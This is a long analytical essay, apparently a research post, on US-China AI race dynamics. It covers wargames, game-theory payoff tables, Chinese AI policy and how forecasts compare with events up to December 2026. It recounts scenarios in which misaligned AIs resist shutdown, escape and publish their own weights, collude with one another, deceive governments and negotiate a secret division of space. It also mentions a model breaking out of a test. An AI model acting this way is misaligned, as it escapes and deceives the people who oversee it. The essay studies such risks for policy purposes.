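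This matches the worked model, in which one confident government is enough to start a race. In light of the exercise, it may also matter which government is worried. A worried government with a large advantage in computing power can offer concessions, while one that is behind must rely mostly on threats. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pressed for a deal earlier. But the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build up its chip supply or find allies.

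The organisers largely determined who would want a treaty by fixing the two governments' attitudes and America's advantage in computing power before play began. The failure to win over Brazil was less predictable, and a game with only two states could not have shown it. The players also learned that once AIs were capable enough, everyone with power needed them as advisers, and the AIs used human quarrels to advance their own goals. An AI could take over by persuasion early in the game, before it was superhumanly persuasive. The player who described the games doubted that real AIs would be quite so persuasive.

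In one game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. MAIM's supporters mostly discuss how long such an attack would delay the leader. The game raised the possibility that successful sabotage would also start a fight over the factories needed to rebuild.

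### Evidence from a small number of games

None of these exercises can show how likely a race, a treaty or a war is. All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI. If only half of all such groups would want this, four out of four would still have a one in 16 chance of doing so. That calculation also assumes a random sample, but RAND invited people who knew or cared about AI policy. In at least 25 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

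Repeating an exercise would not remove a bias that every run shares. If the script always includes a moonshot that China has already started, a hundred runs would provide no evidence about whether China would start one. The games are also not fully independent, because Intelligence Rising's facilitators exchanged lessons between games and RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency after each run.

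War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests using AI players, which can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players might play dozens over months. AI players would also leave fuller records of their reasoning. But many games with one AI model would precisely measure how that model tends to play, and a president might behave quite differently.

A single game can still reveal a missing option or a gap in a plan. For example, it can show that a back channel to Beijing would be hard to set up during an attack, even if it can't show how often officials would want one. The discussions also show where officials hesitate, which Girven counts among the main things RAND is collecting.

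*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which players hesitated to act. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers, using RAND's format. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. The ministers spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed. In the second turn, a competing model with few safeguards became freely available, so pressuring the first developer was no longer enough.

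Most of the superpower scenarios assume that a government quickly recognises a dangerous AI and then decides what to do. The European exercises suggest that a government may be slow to recognise the danger. If a rival were close to superintelligence, that delay could matter more than the choice between racing and restraint.

Exercises with people who held real power would be better evidence, but their results are secret. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began holding planning meetings about AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

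Organisers could learn more from their games by changing one rule at a time. Smith and colleagues plan something like this for Robot Insurgency, in which future players might be able to identify the attacker quickly. If they then agreed on a response, better investigation of attacks would be worth funding. In Intelligence Rising, designers could give teams credit for delaying a dangerous AI, or continue the game for several turns after the first deployment. If teams still refused to wait, the scoring would be less likely to explain their haste.

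## China's aims and the players left out of two-state tables

Most of the scenarios assume that China ranks the outcomes of a race much as the United States does. The wargames are a poor test of this assumption, because scriptwriters and players outside China chose most of the Chinese moves. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before AI escapes human control, that it can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many people who rely on the last step admit they know little about China, so he asked a dozen specialists.

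### Racing to AGI or spreading AI

Beijing's published targets are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, regards these figures as aspirations. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). AGI appears in part of one sentence, a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Even so, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

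The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) found that earlier official texts seemed to use it for general-purpose AI, as opposed to AI built for one task. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot are clearer, and both say they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go on to become a superintelligence that improves itself.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes Wu's remarks as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, while Chan thinks they show how far the companies and the government differ. A chief executive's ambitions are weak evidence of a government's, so Chan looks at what Beijing does. In February 2026, he saw it doing none of the things he would expect of a government racing to AGI: importing as many advanced Nvidia chips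 as possible, taking over private data centres and stopping companies from giving away their best models.

The limits on chip imports are the strongest of Chan's signs, because they hold Chinese developers back now. But a government preparing for a long race might accept that delay to end its dependence on American chips. The release of open models is weaker evidence, since a country that is behind has fewer secrets to protect.

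Spreading AI could also be a route to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Z.ai, describing an AI that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar approach in the city of Wuhan. If this approach works, Washington may see a programme that Beijing considers ordinary industrial policy as part of a race to AGI.

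Specialists have become less sure that China is not pursuing AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that showed DeepSeek's founder was devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety work. The evidence is consistent with China's leading laboratories wanting AGI while its government mainly wants AI used in every industry.

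### What China says and proposes

Chinese official media published stronger warnings about loss of control during 2026. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first. In July an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?"), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong (2026) used the incident to argue that the risk was real.

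In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. VandeHei had written in September that China's leadership worried less about rogue AI than about AI turning against the regime. The November article is some evidence against that, although it may express only the journal's view.

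The article did not call for a slowdown, and Zhong explicitly rejects refusing to develop AI. What Beijing would accept may therefore depend on what "restrain" means. A halt to all AI progress would deny China much of what it wants, which could put it in deadlock. A halt to superintelligence alone would let China keep spreading AI through factories and services.

China's international proposals have focused on development and shared rules. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). In the same speech he called for common technical standards and help for poorer countries. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" (Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable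 global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026)). American chip controls are an obvious target of that phrase.

Xi has agreed to a regular AI dialogue with Washington. At their November meeting, he told Donald Trump that the two countries should coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reported proposals would limit how capable an AI either country may build.

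### When only one side sees a race

Suppose that Washington has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of the worked model. Beijing sees the same risks, but gains so much from spreading existing AI that it values mutual restraint at 0.85 instead of 0.5. Racing alone would bring it only 0.8, so it is in an assurance game. In each cell the American payoff comes first:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
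| **United States restrains** | 0.5, 0.85 | −0.1, 0.8 |
| **United States races** | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The only equilibrium is for both countries to race, as in the earlier example of a confident and a cautious government. China won't slow down in this game, but only because America won't.

The difference matters if Washington moves first and China can see what it has done. If the United States races, China follows and each gets 0.2. If the United States holds back, China does too, and the United States gets 0.5. Washington should therefore hold back first, provided that China would notice if the United States resumed racing. Against a China with prisoner's dilemma preferences, this would fail, because China would race ahead. Beijing would achieve nothing by moving first in either case.

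If both countries chose at the same time, China should hold back only if it were at least 86% sure that the United States would too. Compared with racing, holding back would raise China's payoff by just 0.05 if the United States also held back, and lower it by 0.3 if the United States raced.

Beijing may also think coming second is tolerable. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma was real but that he doubted superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown it works. If China values second place at 0.7 instead of zero, holding back while the United States races is worth 0.53 to it, compared with 0.48 for racing too. China then holds back whatever the United States does, and the United States races alone.

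In that case Washington gains little from a treaty, because it already gets 0.8. Both countries still face the 10% risk of catastrophe. The one-sided race lasts only while Beijing values second place above 0.6, and American talk of total victory could lower that value. Some Chinese writers already want more than second place. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), published by a Party journal, praises China's strength in applications but calls the step from following to leading a problem the country must solve.

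### Leaders' private interests

A leader may gain or lose from AI in ways the country does not. VandeHei cites a public warning by China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, that AI could threaten the country's political security. If Chinese leaders otherwise had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a private loss of more than 0.3 from building superintelligence would make them prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. But they also want AI that lets them monitor and steer the economy. They may therefore be personally better off with weaker AI they can control than with a superintelligence they might not be able to control.

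RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) argued that preventing a race to superintelligence would suit Trump's wish to be a peacemaker. Whether prestige deters cheating can depend on when it arrives. Suppose a president values the prestige of a treaty at 0.4 and receives it on signing. Keeping the treaty is then worth 0.9 and breaking it 1.2, so cheating is still better by 0.3. If the prestige depended on the treaty lasting, keeping the treaty would still be worth 0.9, but breaking it would be worth only 0.8.

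The two-state reasoning still works here, but the payoffs are those of whoever decides, so national interests alone do not reveal the game.

### Companies inside one country

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind it and China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. If no secrets leaked, the US government could pause the three American companies for five months and keep the country's lead over China. If OpenBrain paused alone, it would lose its lead at home after one month. A company can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if its country is in an assurance game.

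The companies rush to sell their AI as well as improve it because they need money for computing power. NeuroMorph releases an AI that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Public outcry leads Congress to require safety evaluations, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Competition causes the accident, which also gives people an early warning.

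The later choices differ from those in *AI 2027*:

| Choice | *AI 2027* | Three close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to stop Agent-4 | A committee splits 6–4 | The President orders a shutdown |
| Who tests Agent-4 | OpenBrain's own researchers | The government, using a rival company's AI |
| Which company receives the pooled computing power | OpenBrain | Elaris Labs |
| When Washington accepts a treaty | After superintelligence arrives | Before it arrives |

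The United States loses less by shutting down Agent-4 when it has another strong American AI. In the earlier calculation for the Oversight Committee, if Agent-4 has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the United States should stop it as long as the country would still have at least a one-in-three chance of winning with a safe AI. Those odds are much easier to believe when a rival company is one month behind. Elaris has also kept its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its competitors have, so the President has a safer company to favour.

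Close rivals do not explain all these differences, because AI Futures Project also let Agent-4 resist its shutdown and assumed slightly easier alignment, a more competent government and more persuasive AI.

Some real companies want help with the same problem. Fang (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger of AI?"), reports that by early October 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had supported slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed it. Jung (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* ("The age when AI develops AI"), describes proposals from 22 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers want companies to report how far they have automated their research, regulators to work inside the companies, and a way to pause development that fails safety standards.

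The White House has instead obtained a joint safety commitment from leading companies, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes as voluntary, so each company is tempted to break it. Restraint between companies therefore needs checks and penalties, just as it does between two states, and a government can impose them more easily at home than abroad. Beijing would have to impose them on laboratories that want AGI more than it does.

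### Middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some influence but without the most advanced AI. In most of the scenarios they have minor roles, such as hosting data centres in *AI 2040* or joining RAND's coalition of democracies. The AI Futures Project's 2026 story gives them more choices. In early November 2027, after the President orders its shutdown, an escaped Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its services to several dozen governments, telling them that the United States wants permanent dominance and that only Agent-4 can help them resist.

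Washington responds by threatening trade restrictions on countries that host Agent-4. It offers countries that reject Agent-4 a share of a fund containing 15% of America's AI computing power, if they admit American inspectors. The closest allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Germany and France, also get votes on decisions that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. More than a dozen other countries, among them India, Brazil and Russia, refuse inspection and begin to use Agent-4.

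A middle power's choice depends on how it compares dependence on Agent-4 with dependence on the United States. Suppose that a reliable Agent-4 would be worth 0.7 to a country, a treacherous one −1 and the American offer 0.4. The country should host Agent-4 only if it puts the chance of treachery below about 18%. If it distrusts Washington enough to value the offer at only 0.1, that threshold rises to about 35%. American assurances that make the offer more valuable to middle powers therefore also make them less likely to host a rogue AI.

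Iran then attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones. In the two-state sabotage game only the laggard could attack, but here a country with no leading AI company attacks a country that only hosts the computers. The logic of that game still applies to each potential attacker, though each has its own chance of success and expected losses. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove the danger from the other potential attackers.

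Middle powers could also make American restraint more believable. If allies can block a bid for dominance, the United States gains less by racing alone and China has less to fear. China might still see those allies as Washington's friends, so a mediator that both sides trusted would reassure it more. The new organisation in Shanghai has a wider membership, but its reported aims do not include letting members stop a Chinese AI project. At its launch, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, said "every nation needs a seat at the table", which is a larger role than either superpower has offered.

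### AI systems with their own aims

Before its shutdown, Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with Agent-4. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so they keep cooperating. China's leaders believe the improved Chinese AI is working for them.

More competing AIs make both good and bad outcomes more likely. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of producing an aligned AI, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed and a 97% chance that at least one would fail. The result depends on whether the aligned AI and its human supporters can contain the others. In the story, Elaris' AI, Elara-3, is aligned and has most of America's computing power behind it, while its opponents are free to lie and help criminals.

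By December the two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. Russia and China are threatening a nuclear response to further American progress. The misaligned AIs offer Elara-3 a deal to leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of outer space, and Elara-3 advises the White House to accept.

Whether that is good advice depends on how people value space. Suppose full victory is worth 1 and a lost war is worth −1. A 90% chance of victory then makes fighting worth 0.8, before subtracting the damage from the war. For people who think Earth and a quarter of space would give them 80% of everything they want, the deal is also worth 0.8, so they should take it to avoid any damage. People who value space in proportion to its size get only 0.25 from the deal, and should fight unless the damage would exceed 0.55.

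The public part of the deal is an arms control treaty, signed by the end of 2027, that begins by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. A jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, later enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space. The two-state conclusion that rivals need credible commitments still holds, since the AIs need them too, but the scenario drops the assumption that governments receive the payoffs from their own treaties. China's leaders sign what looks like mutual restraint, but their AI has betrayed them, and their government later falls.

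Kokotajlo found the scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have followed. The scenario's main writer also thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed, and kept it in place partly because that was easier to model.

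## How the scenarios' steps compare with events so far

In many of the scenarios, AI speeds up AI research, one country gains a lead, its government takes control of the leading companies, and that government and its rival then bargain or fight. Events up to December 2026 are a fairly good test of the technical steps. The political steps are harder to judge, because most of what governments have done would make sense in several of the four games.

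### The pace of progress

In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress during 2025 at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The comparison covered 15 numerical predictions as well as more general ones, including these:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard set of programming tasks, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
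| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. Programming scores fell furthest behind the predictions, rising from 72% by only about a fifth of the expected gain.

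In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the range becomes about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Its later forecasts moved the other way. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless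 developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and guessed that AI assistance explained about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that *AI 2027* reaches this level five months later.

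The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Another measure, the time horizon, suggests that AI is still behind the *AI 2027* scenario. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The February grading took the *AI 2027* pace to be a horizon of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% reliability, and that horizons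 were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 27 hours to 120 would take about eight months, and reaching 120 hours at 80% reliability would take longer.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

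The two measures disagree partly because they cover different models. METR's study of Anthropic included unreleased models, while the 27-hour figure is for public ones. The evidence therefore supports the step in which AI speeds up AI research, at roughly the time given in *AI 2027*, but it doesn't yet show that the later steps will come as quickly.

### Automated tasks and automated research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to do essentially all of the research, because any work left to people limits the overall speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would be at most ten times faster. To make it 50 times faster, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, AI would have to do at least 98% of the work.

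The companies' own figures fall far short of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's research that AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure relies partly on ratings by Anthropic's own AI, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out.

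In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. A November follow-up by OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

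Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger effect from METR's findings. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally, doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires tripling progress in algorithms. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so this tripling takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain.

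These figures are hard to reconcile with the 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast. For Cotra's estimate to be right, AI must also be greatly speeding up the work that people still lead. That is possible, because an assistant can save hours on a task without completing most of it. Otherwise the acceleration has other causes or is smaller than METR thinks.

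In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimates from OpenAI's internal data that the company's AI completes tasks of about 12 minutes 80% of the time. That is 133 times shorter than the task length extrapolated from METR's chart. This weakens forecasts based on the chart, but an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

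AI is weakest at the work that would have to be automated last. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success in choosing a research direction is likewise slow to appear and hard to score. OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' judgement, though they credited AI with helping to produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

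Full automation might not lead to an explosion either. Tom Davidson, who wanted to limit computing power more tightly than *AI 2040* does, divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026):

- Better AI provides more research labour.
- More labour increases total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power gets in the way.
- More effort produces better AI.

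Davidson thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger. A doubling of progress also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would keep extra labour from helping much, though the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson now expects AI to automate research sooner, but still considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

That distinction matters for the games because a few months' lead is far more likely to be decisive if automation sets off an explosion. Governments will probably have to choose before they know whether it will. The forecast for 2027 also strengthens the case for regulating American companies before any deal with China, since the deal in *AI 2040* does not start until 2029.

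### The gap between American and Chinese AI

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

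*AI 2027* puts China six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind a year later. The public gap is close to these figures and far smaller than the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted.

Public models are an imperfect measure of the gap between countries. The strongest American models may be unreleased, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when internal models are included. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Companies can also run their AI on far more computing power than their customers can, which makes the same model more useful for research.

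Copying also distorts the comparison. A company that trains its AI on a stronger model's answers may match that model's benchmark scores without being able to build the next one. Stolen methods or weights, however, could remove a real lead overnight. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that replaces researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights.

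By a rough calculation, an American company that progressed at 1.9 times the old rate for a year would have extended its lead over a Chinese company still progressing at the old rate by about 11 months of old-rate progress. The public gap is three months, which suggests that either Chinese developers have also sped up, by using AI themselves or copying American advances, or American companies are keeping much of their gain to themselves.

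### How much safety a lead could buy

If the three-month estimate is right and China progresses independently at the same pace, American developers could stop for three months before China caught up. They could instead run at half speed for six months, but they would still make three months' worth of AI progress in that time, so safety researchers would again gain only three extra months.

China's dependence on American ideas makes the American lead last longer. If half of China's progress comes from America, as in the earlier illustration, a complete American stop halves China's pace and the lead lasts six months. That is just long enough for the six-month pause Aschenbrenner had in mind, but it would leave none of the lead for bargaining, which his plan also needed. If its new, safer AI were good enough, the United States could also use its advantage in chips to pull ahead again, as it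 does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

The February grading put the leading American company's domestic rivals at most two months behind, so no single American company has even a three-month lead to use on safety. Any plan to use the American lead that way therefore needs a way to restrain all the leading companies together. The grading also supports MIRI's objection that *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain too large a lead. The AI Futures Project's later story, with American rivals one month behind, is closer to events so far.

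If recent figures for the lead are correct, there would be time for a short check on a worrying model, such as the tests that expose Agent-4, but little time to solve a hard research problem. A president would also have to decide without knowing whether the real lead was three months, nine months or zero.

### Government control over releases

Aschenbrenner predicted a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found growing involvement by national security agencies but no such project. Instead, the government has gained some control over which models companies may release.

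An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, concludes that all this amounts to licensing in practice.

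These events count against the idea that officials would be slow to act before a crisis. In *AI 2027*, the White House leaves OpenBrain largely alone until China steals a model in February 2027. The actual US government moved against Anthropic, a leading developer, eight months before that date, using powers it already had. But Anthropic's models were available again after 19 days, and the order gave officials no control over the company's research.

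The withdrawal fits all four preference orders. A government that wants to win would keep its best AI away from rivals, and one that fears catastrophe would want the power to stop a dangerous model. Controls on release don't slow a race whose decisive steps take place in private. A limit on training, or on using AI for research inside a company, would slow the United States somewhat, so it would reveal more about the government's preferences.

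Secrecy also limits what China can learn from them. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Even if Washington used its new powers to slow American companies, Beijing would have little reason to believe that it had.

### Chip controls

Before a US rule took effect on November 19, 2026, Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Nvidia then stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

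The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. If each release brought as much improvement as before and other Chinese companies slowed equally, China's pace would halve. After a year, a three-month American lead would have grown to about nine months. That would give the United States more time to spend on safety, if it chose to.

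It would also put China closer to its position in the more dangerous scenarios. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers war because it expects the American chip advantage to become permanent, and RAND's *Mushroom Cloud Computing* describes a similar fear. Alternatively, the prospect of losing could make Beijing more willing to accept a deal, as Kokotajlo hopes. The rule is too recent for anyone to know which effect is stronger.

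Weakening a rival is useful in a prisoner's dilemma, in chicken and in deadlock, and also in an assurance game if Washington doubts that China will hold back. The rule alone is therefore weak evidence of which game Washington is in. The terms on which Washington would lift it would be better evidence. A government in deadlock would keep the controls even if China offered verified restraint in return, while a government in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would at least want to negotiate.

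AI Forecast Ledger also relays reports that investigators found Nvidia's most powerful chips, which were not approved for export to China, in at least two Chinese data centres. The smuggling that could complicate a treaty like the one in *AI 2040* appears to be real, but the discovery suggests that large clusters are difficult to keep secret.

### Calls for a slowdown or a ban

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. He proposed slowing progress, not halting it, and said that it would "still seem fast". Anthropic has published figures on its use of AI in research, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. In November, *We Must Pace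 the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

If Amodei means what he says, he prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so the game among the companies, as he sees it, is not deadlock. Anthropic has kept developing stronger AI. In chicken, a company sure that its rivals would race would give way, so a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game fits better. Anthropic would keep its word once its competitors slowed down in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Laws and inspections would make that difference less important.

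Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that left everyone in their present positions would suit the leader, and might give it a high payoff from restraint even if it did not fear catastrophe. But OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also responded favourably, and their companies would gain less from keeping the current ranking. Their responses do not commit them to anything, so limits on their own computing power would be better evidence that they are willing to slow down.

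Few of the scenarios have company leaders calling for restraint. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders argue against slowing down, and public pressure to do so comes from outside the company. Some real leaders have asked for restraint earlier than the fictional ones do, although the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, goes much further. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It objects that the full bill would apply to existing systems.

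A ban that applied regardless of what China did would suit a government in a game of chicken, where it would rather lose than have both countries race, or in harmony, where restraint is best whatever the other side does. It could also fit an assurance game if the sponsors expected China to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would be a mistake unless China could be restrained too. The bill is evidence of what its sponsors and perhaps their voters prefer, while the administration's preferences are closer to those implied by its chip rule.

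The narrower ban fits the technical evidence better. It targets the automation of research, which METR and the AI Futures Project consider the urgent danger, and would leave most uses of AI alone. Lifland and colleagues likewise want an industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. But the line would be hard to draw because the companies' figures change gradually. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, and no obvious threshold separates that share from one a ban should forbid.

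### Talks between the United States and China

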